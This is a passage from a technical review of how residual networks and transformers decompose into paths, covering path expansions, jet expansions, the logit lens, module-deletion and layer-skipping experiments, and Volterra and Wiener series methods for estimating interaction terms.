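The proof is by induction on the number of blocks. For a single block, the formula is z + λF₁(z). We then assume the formula holds for the first n − 1 blocks and call their output X.

1. The last block adds λFₙ(X) to X.
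2. X differs from z by λ times the sum of the earlier Fᵢ(z), plus terms of order λ².
3. A Taylor expansion around z therefore gives Fₙ(X) = Fₙ(z) + λ Σᵢ Fₙ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ²), where i runs over the earlier blocks.
4. Multiplying by λ and adding X puts Fₙ(z) into the first-order sum and every pair that ends in block n into the second-order sum. This is the formula for n blocks.

The second-order term is Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z), which differs from the plain composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)). It measures how much block j's output changes when block i nudges the stream away from z. In the two-module case at x = 1, the expansion is

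y = 1 + 0.7λ + 0.2λ² + 0.05λ³.

The coefficient 0.2 is the second module's slope at 1, which is 0.4, times the first module's output of 0.5. This is exactly the interaction term that the plain path sum omits. The plain composition, 0.05, appears only at third order, through the second module's curvature. At λ = 1, the expansion through second order gives 1.90, compared with 1.75 for the plain path sum and a true output of 1.95.

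Order in λ also differs from path length. The third-order term above uses the first module twice and the second once, although no path enters a module twice. Dherin and Munn therefore give C(n,k) only as a lower bound on the number of terms at order k. They add that terms beyond second order involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret.

The theorem describes what happens as λ goes to zero, but an ordinary transformer has λ = 1. Its expansion also takes every derivative at z, the stream before the first block, even for the last block, whose actual input may be very different. Suppose z = −0.1, the first block always adds 0.5, and the second is a ReLU. The ReLU receives 0.4 and returns 0.4. But its value and all its derivatives are zero at −0.1, so the expansion gives it zero output at every order.

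The whole-network version of the theorem also assumes that the step after the last block is a linear map plus a constant. A transformer normalises the stream at that point, so the final step needs its own expansion.

### How quickly long paths can add up

Whether it is safe to stop at length two depends on how strongly each block acts. Take n linear blocks with relative gain g, meaning that a block's output is at most g times as long as its input. A path of length k then contributes at most gᵏ times the length of the original input. All paths of length k together contribute at most C(n,k)gᵏ, and the bound for all lengths is (1 + g)ⁿ. For 24 blocks:

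| Gain g | Bound for all paths | Bound for lengths 0 to 2 | Share of the bound beyond length 2 | Cut-off length that leaves under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.1% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9.85 | 6.16 | 37% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 16,834 | 82 | 99.5% | 14 |

At a gain of 0.5, each additional block halves a path's strength, but there are so many more long paths that the bound peaks around length eight.

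These figures are a worst case because they assume that all the terms point in the same direction. If an independent coin toss set the sign of each block, many terms would cancel, and on average their squares would add up rather than their sizes. Together, the paths beyond length two would then have a typical size of about 0.04%, 4% and 94% of the output's typical size for the three gains. Cancellation therefore makes the remainder much smaller at a gain of 0.1 but barely changes it at 0.5.

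Applying the bound to a real model requires the largest gain over all possible inputs to a block. Measuring how much each block adds on ordinary prompts gives an average, and a block with a small average can still strongly amplify a rare direction. In a nonlinear network, the interaction terms must also be added to the bound.

### Scaling blocks by depth

Dherin and Munn use the growing number of terms to explain why very deep networks have usually needed normalisation. Without it, the terms can add up to an enormous output. Making each block weaker as the network gets deeper is another remedy, and the natural choices for λ are 1/n and 1/√n. If each block has a gain of 1 before scaling, the linear arithmetic for large n is:

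| Scale λ | Terms | Size of all terms of length k | Size of the whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | aligned | 1/k! | about 2.7 at any depth |
| 1/n | random signs | 1/√(nᵏk!) | close to 1 |
| 1/√n | aligned | √(nᵏ)/k! | grows roughly as e to the power √n |
| 1/√n | random signs | 1/√k! | about 1.6 at any depth |

A scale of 1/n keeps the output bounded even in the worst case, but if the signs are random, it is so small that the blocks barely change the stream. A scale of 1/√n suits random signs, but the output would explode if the terms were aligned.

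Dherin and Munn trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and report these accuracies:

| Method | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| normalisation, λ = 1 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| no normalisation, λ = 1 | 85.2% | failed to train | failed to train |
| no normalisation, λ = 1/n | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| no normalisation, λ = 1/√n | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

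The larger scale trained better, and the gap was widest in the deepest network. In a separate experiment with 16 blocks, accuracy rose with λ up to 1/√n, and training failed at every larger value tested. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much.

With a scale of 1/√n and random signs, the paths beyond length two together have about 28% of the typical size of the output, however deep the network is. This figure assumes a gain of 1, and training changes both gains and signs, so it does not measure their size in the trained classifiers. But the results give no reason to expect higher-order terms to be negligible in a network that trains well. Dherin and Munn leave transformers to future work.

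### Jet expansions

The theorem expands every block around the same point. Chen and colleagues let the user choose several points, one for each signal of interest. Their building block is the jet, a Taylor polynomial treated as a function. The jet of order k of a function f at a centre c is

f(c) + f′(c)(u − c) + ½f″(c)(u − c)² + …,

with terms up to the k-th derivative. Getting these derivatives requires access to the network's internals, unlike a truncated Volterra series, which researchers can fit to inputs and outputs alone.

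Suppose a block receives the sum u = a + b. A jet expansion then goes as follows:

1. Choose the centres, here a and b.
2. Choose the order k.
3. Compute the jet at each centre, and evaluate both jets at the full sum u.
4. Choose weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and multiply each jet by its weight. The weighted jets are the terms of the expansion.
5. Subtract these terms from the block's real output. The difference is the remainder.

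The averaging works because f(u) equals any weighted average of copies of itself, and each jet approximates one copy. The resulting terms can then serve as centres for expanding the next block. Expanding the final normalisation and the map to logits in the same way turns the terms into paths from input to output. Expanding every block gives 2ⁿ paths even in a nonlinear network, but the paths have weights and the expansion leaves a remainder.

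In the two-module case, the second module receives 1 from the input and 0.5 from the first module, and returns 0.45. With equal weights, the expansion of this module gives:

| Order | Jet centred on 1 | Jet centred on 0.5 | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The order-zero jets are the two plain paths, but the weights halve each one before they are added. The order-one jet centred on 1 is 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.5. The product 0.4 × 0.5 is the interaction term again, so a path that supposedly starts from the input alone also contains the first module's output.

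At order two, both jets are exact, and so is every weighted average of them. Equal weights assign 0.225 to each centre, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 assign 0.405 to one and 0.045 to the other. Nothing in the network favours either split, so a small remainder, like an exact total, is weak evidence about the individual terms.

Chen and colleagues either keep the weights equal or fit them to minimize the remainder on a given input. At order one, fitting would put all the weight on the centre at 1 and cut the remainder from 0.125 to 0.05.

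For networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, Chen and colleagues prove that an exact first-order expansion exists. Their example is a single unit that receives one positive and one negative signal. All the weight must go to the positive centre if the signals' total is positive, and to the negative centre if it is negative. The correct weights depend on whether the unit is active, much as freezing depends on a recorded run. If units in the same layer need opposite choices, each unit needs its own weights rather than one weight per signal shared across the layer.

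### Why a higher order may not help

In an ordinary Taylor approximation, one can move the input close enough to the centre to make the error negligible. In a jet expansion, the distance is fixed once the user picks the centres, because the network determines the full stream. Raising the order helps only if the Taylor series converges at that distance.

Normalisation can violate this condition because it divides by the size of the stream. For example, expanding 1/u around u = 1 and evaluating the result at u = 3 gives 1, −1, 3 and −5 at orders zero to three, which move further from the true value of one third at each order. A jet centred on one block's output has the same problem when the full stream is three times as large. ReLU fails differently. Its derivatives beyond the first are zero, so adding higher-order terms cannot reduce an error caused by centring the expansion on the wrong side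 of zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder generally does not vanish as the order rises. They describe their method as a way of rewriting a network, not as an approximation with a guarantee. Their 2024 paper omits one second-order result for GPT-2-large because it matched the model poorly. The order is thus a setting to test on each model, since a higher order is not always better.

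### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens is a widely used method for interpreting language models. It applies the final normalisation and the map to logits directly to the residual stream after some layer, then reads off the most likely token. As the blog post *J-Space* explains, this is the token the model would produce if all later blocks added nothing.

The logit lens is a zeroth-order jet expansion of the final step, with the intermediate stream as its only centre. The remainder is the entire effect of the later blocks on the logits.

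Chen and colleagues also tried higher orders. They ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". The plain logit lens returned "Supporters" at every position after the first block, and at most positions until near the end. The first-order version matched the model's final top token at five of eight positions after the first block. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher orders trace indirect effects of early layers.

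A simpler explanation for at least part of this improvement is that the first-order version uses the model's final stream. It adds the derivative of the final step times the difference between the final stream and the intermediate one. If the final step were linear, the result would equal the model's logits at every layer, whatever that layer contained. Good agreement after the first block may therefore be weak evidence about what that block has computed.

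The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses a derivative but does not need the final stream of the current prompt. According to *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, it multiplies the intermediate stream by an average derivative of the final stream with respect to that layer, which the replication estimated from 1,000 prompts. The blog post *J-Lens* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, and the logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. These models are old and small, but the results show that adding a first derivative does not automatically improve on order zero.

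### What cosine similarity can show

To measure the remainder, Chen and colleagues compare the expansion's logits with the model's own by cosine similarity, because the plain difference between them depends heavily on the sentence. Averaged over 100 sentences, the similarity was mostly between 0.85 and 1 for GPT-2, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo.

The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues also gives scores for the single phrase above. Here every block's output serves as a centre for expanding the final step, and the weights are fitted to the phrase:

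| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.977 | 0.993 |

For GPT-Neo at order one, the expansion and the model agree on the top token at all eight positions. For GPT-2 at order one, the score is higher, at 1.000, but they agree at only one of eight positions. At order zero, GPT-2 has the same score and they agree at five.

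A shared offset in the logits can make the cosine similarity high even when the expansion gives very different predictions from the model. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model's logits are 101, 100 and 99 while the expansion gives 99, 100 and 101. The expansion reverses the ranking and lowers the probability of the model's top token from 67% to 9%. The cosine similarity is still 0.9999, because both vectors consist mostly of the common value 100. This common value does not affect the predictions, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting each vector's mean first gives a cosine similarity of −1.

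Cosine similarity also ignores scale. Logits of 1 and 0 give the first of two tokens a probability of 73%, and logits of 10 and 0 give it more than 99.99%, although the two vectors point in the same direction.

A low score shows that the expansion's logits differ from the model's in more than scale, but a high score establishes much less. Subtracting the mean, comparing probabilities and checking the top token would catch the failures above, though these checks still test only the total. If the weights were fitted to the same input, part of the agreement also comes from the fitting.

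### Paths with a deliberately large remainder

In some uses, Chen and colleagues expect the remainder to be large. A path that skips all attention depends only on the current token, so they can evaluate it for every token in the vocabulary and list the next tokens it scores highest, without running the model on any text. They call the resulting pairs jet bigrams and use them, among other things, to look for toxic associations in a model's weights. They argue that such a path can be worth understanding by itself, even though it covers a small part of what the model does.

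This is reasonable as long as the claim concerns only that part, and interventions can test the claim. In OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found MLPs whose bigrams favoured particular word endings, such as "-ing". In every case they list, removing an MLP lowered the logits for its endings, by 0.58 to 14.61. Removing an unrelated MLP might lower some of the same logits, so the drops alone do not show that these MLPs have a special role.

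The evidence for attention heads is weaker. Chen and colleagues identified roles for several heads in the first layer of OLMo-7B from similar lists of three tokens. Removing four of these heads lowered the relevant logits by only 0.0001 to 0.157. They suggest this may be because other components produce the same effect and because their lists left out all paths through MLPs. The bigrams and three-token lists correctly predicted the direction of each change but gave little indication of its size.

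## Testing how much long paths contribute

Worst-case bounds reveal little about a trained network, where long paths may be weak or cancel out. Researchers have therefore measured the contribution of long paths directly, by deleting modules, cutting off all paths above a chosen length, or sorting paths by the type of module they enter. Deleting a module tests how much the network depends on it. The best-known deletion study concluded that modules act independently of one another, which deletion does not test.

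### Deleting modules from an image classifier

In 2016, Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 modules (110 layers) on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a 15-layer VGG, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single module of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few modules that lower the image's resolution, where deletion had a modest effect. A 66-module network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, behaved similarly.

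Veit and colleagues then deleted several modules at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. The error also rose smoothly when they swapped pairs of modules, so that later processing steps ran before earlier ones. An ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, also gets worse gradually as it loses members. They concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble and do not strongly depend on one another.

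The network was not very robust, however. With ten modules deleted, its error was about 20%, compared with 6.1% for an intact 54-module network. With 20 deleted, performance dropped severely. Veit and colleagues explain this pattern by the lengths of the lost paths. If someone deletes d of n modules, the share of paths of length x that survive is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x). For 54 modules, this gives:

| Path length | 1 module deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
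|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

According to the formula, deleting ten modules removes most of the paths that are 5 to 17 modules long, although Veit and colleagues argue that these paths matter most and that many of them survive. The network still classifies about 80% of images correctly, perhaps because the surviving paths duplicate the lost ones, or because the number of paths is a poor guide to performance. The surviving paths also change, because every module after a deletion receives a different input.

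### Gradients and training through short paths

The range of 5 to 17 modules comes from a measurement of gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights. More than 95% of the network's paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. To measure the gradient at each path length, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen modules and around all the others. They took 1,000 such measurements per length and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with length. They then multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

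As in the two-module case, these gradients are terms of the network's slope, not of its output, and they depend on one another. A module that adds the same vector for every input passes back no gradient, but it can still change the prediction. Multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths also ignores cancellation between paths.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch of images. Path lengths in training centred on 11.5 and never exceeded 23. The network's error was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.10% for ordinary training. This network therefore did not need longer paths in training, but a network trained with them may still use them.

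### Why small effects do not establish independence

Logits can change a lot without changing accuracy. Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 higher than the next-highest logit. Deleting either module A or module B reduces this lead to 3, but deleting both reduces it to −1. If the modules were independent, deleting both would leave a lead of 2. Neither single deletion changes the model's answer, so a test of accuracy after single deletions would miss the interaction.

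Averaging over random deletions can hide an interaction too. If a network fails only when two particular modules out of 54 are both missing, ten random deletions will include both with a probability of (10 × 9)/(54 × 53), or about 3%. The average error would rise slowly and smoothly with the number of deletions, as in an ensemble, even though deleting either module matters only if the other is also missing.

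Deleting a component may also have a small effect because other components compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. The change in the output then measures only the part they did not compensate for, and the deleted component may have contributed much more before the deletion.

### Switching every combination of blocks on and off

A more thorough test covers all combinations of modules. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two image classifiers, ResNet-18, which has 8 residual blocks, and ResNet-34, which has 16. They ran 256 versions of ResNet-18 on each of 10,000 images and 65,536 versions of ResNet-34 on each of 1,000 images.

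Adding the outputs of all versions of ResNet-18 gave logits about 79 times too large. Averaging them corrected most of the excess size, but the average matched the full network's top answer on only 0.6% of images. The output of a reduced network is therefore not the contribution of one path.

To get contributions that do add up, Yan and colleagues used inclusion–exclusion. Let v(T) be the output with only the blocks in set T switched on. The contribution of a set S is what remains after subtracting the contributions of all its smaller subsets:

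Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

In the two-module case at x = 1, the contribution of both modules together is 1.95 − 1.50 − 1.20 + 1.00 = 0.25. This is the sum of the long path's 0.05 and the interaction term's 0.20.

Yan and colleagues then squared the contributions to the predicted class and summed them by the number of blocks involved. The totals peaked at five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, sets of up to three blocks accounted for only 14% of the total. These networks are therefore far from a sum of separate block effects, at least when contributions are measured starting with every block switched off.

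The starting point matters because redundancy can also produce high-order terms. Suppose a network has eight blocks and outputs 1 if at least one block is on and 0 otherwise. Inclusion–exclusion gives each of the 255 nonempty sets of blocks a contribution of +1 or −1, and the sum of squared contributions is largest for sets of four. Yet deleting any seven blocks from the intact network leaves its output unchanged. A network can therefore have strong high-order terms by this measure and still be robust to deletion, as in the experiments of Veit and colleagues. Such simple redundancy does not fully explain the ResNet-18 result, because sets of up to three blocks make up 36% of the squared total in this example.

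Yan and colleagues also tested truncation directly by keeping only the 128 largest of ResNet-18's 255 contributions for each image. These made up 99.7% of the squared total but reproduced the full network's answer on only 88% of images, so a remainder that is small by this measure can still change many predictions. Keeping the largest contributions worked much better than keeping the lowest-order ones.

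Weakening every block moved the contributions towards lower orders, as the expansion in λ predicts. But low-order terms dominate only after changes that break the trained network. Multiplying the block outputs of ResNet-18 by 0.8 changed its answer on 27% of images, and multiplying them by 0.5 changed it on 95%.

Yan and colleagues call the terms that contribute most "experts" and argue that the network implicitly routes each image to some of them. Images of the same class shared more of their largest terms than images of different classes, and shuffling the class labels nearly removed this difference. But "routing" is a strong word for this, because every block runs on every image and most of the large terms are shared. When they kept about 13% of the terms for the full set of logits, the overlap between an image's list of kept terms and a single list for the whole dataset averaged 0.87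 in ResNet-18 and 0.89 in ResNet-34, where 1 means identical. Harder images did not need noticeably more terms or higher-order terms. A fixed list of terms would therefore capture much of the shared structure but miss some of what distinguishes the classes.

### Removing all paths above a chosen length

Deleting a module removes paths of many lengths at once. For attention-only transformers, Elhage and colleagues devised a way to remove only the paths above a chosen length:

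1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The logits now contain only the direct path. Record the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the head outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The logits now contain all paths of length zero and one. Record the loss.
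4. Repeat step 3. Each run lets in paths that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of paths of a given length. The method needs only about one run per layer.

Elhage and colleagues wanted this check because a comparison of weights had shown no significant value composition in their two-layer model, but its many virtual heads could still have had a large combined effect. The ablation showed that their combined effect was small. It kept the attention patterns frozen, so it did not test query and key composition.

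Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 single heads, 9,504 possible chains of two heads and 380,160 chains of three.

The marginal effects also depend on the order in which the method adds paths. If a short path and a long one carry the same information, the method attributes the resulting drop in loss to the short path because it adds that path first. A small drop in loss for long paths therefore means they add little to the short ones, but they might still achieve a low loss by themselves.

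The same procedure runs on networks with MLPs, but it no longer isolates paths. In the two-module case, successive runs give 1.00, 1.70 and 1.95. The last step adds 0.25, which again combines the long path's contribution with the interaction term.

### Skipping layers in language models

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from skipping whole layers, each made up of an attention block and an MLP. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. They measured how much each later layer's own output changed, and took the largest change over all tokens and prompts to avoid missing rare computations.

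Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less, although both affected the current prediction about equally. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, the second half had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. They infer that late layers refine the current prediction largely independently of one another.

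This supports dropping long paths that run through several late layers in a row, but not those that run through many early layers, where the same experiment found strong dependence. In a further test, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer at a time. A few pairs of layers stood out, which an average over all pairs would hide. These pairs were often far apart, as one would expect from mechanisms such as induction heads.

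The result also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues review earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but lowered its performance in mathematics. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the layer-skipping test on models of protein sequences and again found weak effects from later layers. In the models that do not generate sequences from left to right, some early layers also had little effect.

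Some estimates of unused depth use weaker measures. *Void in Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses only about 30% of its 28 layers on MMLU, and that skipping the rest sometimes improves results. The method scores each layer by how much it changes the length of the residual stream vector. A layer can change the vector's direction without changing its length, so this measure can miss a large change in content.

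### Depth and difficulty

If long paths carry multi-step reasoning, models should use later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and on questions that require several facts in sequence, and found no increase in the depth used. They also trained linear maps between the layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. However, small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

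In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some adaptation with a more controlled task. Their prompts were short family stories in which the model had to combine a chain of relations, such as "son" and "sister", into a one-word answer. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Patching experiments showed that models generally began combining information across tokens earlier when the chain was longer, and so spent more layers on it. Both effects were limited in pretrained models and clearer after finetuning on the task, especially when the training did not try to preserve the models' general language ability.

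The two studies may disagree because Csordás and colleagues averaged measurements from several positions in longer answers, while Curth and colleagues looked at a single answer token and controlled the number of steps exactly. Someone who chooses a maximum path length on easy prompts should therefore retest it on harder ones and after finetuning.

### Similar layers do not mean unused depth

Another approach compares the residual stream at different layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines a model's effective depth, which amounts to 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers. The effective depth would be 1 if all layers had identical streams, and would equal the number of layers if their streams had nothing in common.

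Gahtan and colleagues stress that a low effective depth is not evidence that a model leaves its layers unused. Each layer's stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so streams overlap even when every layer writes something entirely new. In that idealised case, the similarity between layers 16 and 32 is one half, and the effective depth of a model with L layers is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2 and is 1.94 for 32 layers. Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models and found that 15 were 20% to 44% below the idealised value. They attribute the gap largely to correlations between what different layers write.

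Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest that layers might do similar work because averaging reduces their errors. They fitted the losses of about 200 language models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern because, if ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√ℓ, and the loss shrinks as the square of that, 1/ℓ. They saw the same scaling in small residual networks trained to imitate deeper ones with unrelated layers.

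They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and that layers may form groups with different functions. In Pythia-12B, for example, one group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts "Seattle". If each group works by averaging, deleting any one layer has little effect, but the path from the first group to the second is still essential. An explanation might then need many individually weak paths of length two, and a rule that keeps only the strongest few paths could miss most of the mechanism.

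### Four types of route through a transformer

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) sorts paths into four routes by the kinds of module they enter. The bypass route enters no module, the attention-only route enters only attention blocks, and the MLP-only route enters only MLPs. The mixed route enters at least one of each, in any order. The split applies to derivatives, so it describes how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the output.

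Shu calculates the derivative four times. Let G be the ordinary derivative, G(A) the derivative with attention outputs held fixed, G(M) the derivative with MLP outputs held fixed, and G(AM) the derivative with both held fixed. Treating f₁ in the two-module case as attention and f₂ as an MLP gives:

| Route | Formula | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bypass | G(AM) | 1.0 |
| attention only | G(M) − G(AM) | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
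| MLP only | G(A) − G(AM) | 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 |
| mixed | G − G(A) − G(M) + G(AM) | 2.4 − 1.6 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.3 |

With only two modules, the four routes are the same as the four terms in the expansion of the derivative. In a larger network, the routes cover every path without listing each one, but they don't separate short paths from long ones. For example, the attention-only route includes paths through any number of attention blocks.

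In trained transformers, the contributions of different routes often partly cancel. Shu divides the square of the summed contributions by the sum of their squares, which gives a ratio below 1 when contributions cancel overall. For changes in background texture in the image classifier ViT-B/16, the ratio was 0.28. In that test and in the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the attention-only and mixed routes tended to have opposite signs, as did the bypass and MLP-only routes. Dropping the mixed route because its paths are complicated would therefore remove a term that partly cancels a simpler one.

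Cancellation does not occur in every model, and its measured size depends on how the paths are grouped. Another image transformer, Swin-T, had a ratio of 1.11 for texture changes. In ViT-B/16, grouping the same total effect by early and late blocks raised the ratio from 0.28 to 0.41. The effects of random changes cancelled about as strongly as those of texture changes in that model, so the cancellation was not specific to texture. It was also not just an artefact of using derivatives, because when Shu held modules fixed in real forward passes, the mixed route opposed the other three by almost the same amount as the derivative predicted, for two sizes of change.

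## Estimating interaction terms from inputs and outputs

The experiments described so far require access to the inside of a network. Engineers and biologists often have to study systems they can't look inside, such as a circuit or the retina. They developed system identification, which infers the relation between a system's inputs and outputs from recordings alone. *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System* (Miller, Vildavski and Norcia, 2008) measures an interaction by sending pulses to two inputs at once and subtracting the responses to each pulse alone from the combined response.

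These measurements of interactions between inputs can show how many input values a description has to multiply together, but they cannot show which path carries an interaction. The hand-built network and its one-step transcoder gave the same answers on all sixteen inputs, so comparing those outputs cannot tell them apart. Researchers can also apply the measurements to part of a network, for example by treating the vector that enters an MLP as the input.

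### The Volterra series

The standard description is the Volterra series, which dates from 1887. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, describe it as a Taylor series with memory. For a system that receives one number x(t) at each time step, the output is

y(t) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i)x(t − i) + Σᵢⱼ h₂(i,j)x(t − i)x(t − j) + Σᵢⱼₖ h₃(i,j,k)x(t − i)x(t − j)x(t − k) + …

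Each index runs from 0 to m − 1, where m is the system's memory, the number of recent inputs that can affect the output. The functions h₁, h₂ and h₃ are called kernels:

- The kernel of degree one, h₁(i), is the weight of the input from i steps ago. In a linear system without a constant term, it equals the response to a single pulse of size 1.
- The kernel of degree two, h₂(i,j), is the weight of the product of two inputs, or of a square when i = j.
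- The kernel of degree three, h₃(i,j,k), does the same for products of three inputs.

Engineers usually call this number the order of the kernel. In the system y(t) = 2x(t) + 0.5x(t)x(t − 1), the kernel of degree one is 2 at i = 0 and zero elsewhere. The product x(t)x(t − 1) appears twice in the double sum, so h₂(0,1) and h₂(1,0) are both 0.25.

A kernel of degree n has one coefficient for every choice of n delays, or mⁿ in total. Coefficients that differ only in the order of the delays are equal, which reduces the number to (m + n − 1)!/(n!(m − 1)!). For a memory of 70 steps:

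| Degree | All coefficients | Distinct coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 2,485 |
| 3 | 343,000 | 59,640 |
| 4 | 24,010,000 | 1,088,430 |

Counting only the distinct coefficients of a degree-n kernel reduces their number by at most a factor of n!, so the number still grows roughly as the number of inputs to the power of the degree. For a kernel of degree five with 256 inputs, Franz and Schölkopf count about 10¹² coefficients, of which about 10¹⁰ are distinct.

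### When a finite series is enough

Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, proved that a finite Volterra series can approximate a system as closely as desired, at all times, under these conditions:

- The system follows the same rule at every time.
- The inputs never exceed some fixed size. In continuous time, their rate of change must also have a limit.
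- The system has fading memory. If two inputs have been similar in the recent past, the present outputs are similar, even if the inputs differed greatly long ago.

Their counterexample is a peak-hold device, which outputs the highest value its input has ever reached. After a single pulse of height 1, its output stays at 1 forever. A finite Volterra series outputs a constant h₀ before the pulse and must return to h₀ long after it. The correct outputs at those times are 0 and 1, so whatever h₀ is, the error is at least one half at some time.

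No Volterra series can exactly reproduce a circuit that clips its signal at a threshold, which creates a kink similar to the one in ReLU. The circuit is linear for small inputs, and a Volterra series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs. A polynomial can still approximate the clipping over a limited range.

The theorem also doesn't give the number of terms needed or a way to find them. Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from inputs and outputs alone. They add in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985) that fading memory is a very broad condition but excludes circuits with truly nonlinear behaviour.

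### Wiener's uncorrelated terms

Fitting a Volterra series is awkward because its terms overlap. If x comes from a bell curve centred on zero, x³ tends to be large and positive when x is, so a linear fit picks up part of any cubic term. Norbert Wiener's solution was to choose the input distribution first and then subtract from each term whatever lower-degree terms can predict. He used white Gaussian noise, in which every value is an independent draw from the same bell curve. For a single input with standard deviation s, the first three terms are multiples of

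x, x² − s² and x³ − 3s²x.

The terms of Wiener's series are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Franz and Schölkopf note that cutting off the series at any degree gives the smallest mean squared error that a polynomial of that degree can achieve on the given input.

Wiener's series can also handle functions that have no Taylor series at the centre of the inputs. Its terms depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function. For ReLU with Gaussian input centred on zero, the linear term explains 73% of the output's variance and the quadratic term another 23%. If the inputs are centred three standard deviations above zero, the unit is almost always active and the linear term explains nearly all the variance.

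Wiener's guarantee is weaker than Boyd and Chua's because it bounds only the average error, not the error on each input. According to Franz and Schölkopf, *The Volterra Representation and the Wiener Expansion* (Palm and Poggio, 1977) showed that some systems have a Wiener series but no Volterra series, and others have a Volterra series but no Wiener series. However, either series can always be converted into the other once it is truncated at a finite degree.

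### Estimation by cross-correlation

A simple way of measuring Wiener's terms helped to make them popular. Lee and Schetzen (1965), in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*, presented the method, which they had derived in an earlier report, *Measurement of the Kernels of a Nonlinear System by Crosscorrelation*. In discrete time it works as follows:

1. Feed the system white Gaussian noise with variance s², and record the input and output.
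2. To find h₁(i), multiply each output by the input from i steps earlier, average the products over the recording and divide by s².
3. To find h₂(i,j), multiply each output by the inputs from i and j steps earlier, average and divide by 2s⁴.
4. For degree n, multiply by n earlier inputs, average and divide by n!s²ⁿ.

When all the delays differ, all other terms average to zero. When some delays are equal, lower-degree terms can also contribute to the average, so researchers first subtract those terms from the output.

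In the example above, the average of y(t)x(t) is 2s², which gives h₁(0) = 2. The average of y(t)x(t)x(t − 1) is 0.5s⁴, which gives h₂(0,1) = 0.25. We can estimate every kernel from a single recording without knowing what is inside the system.

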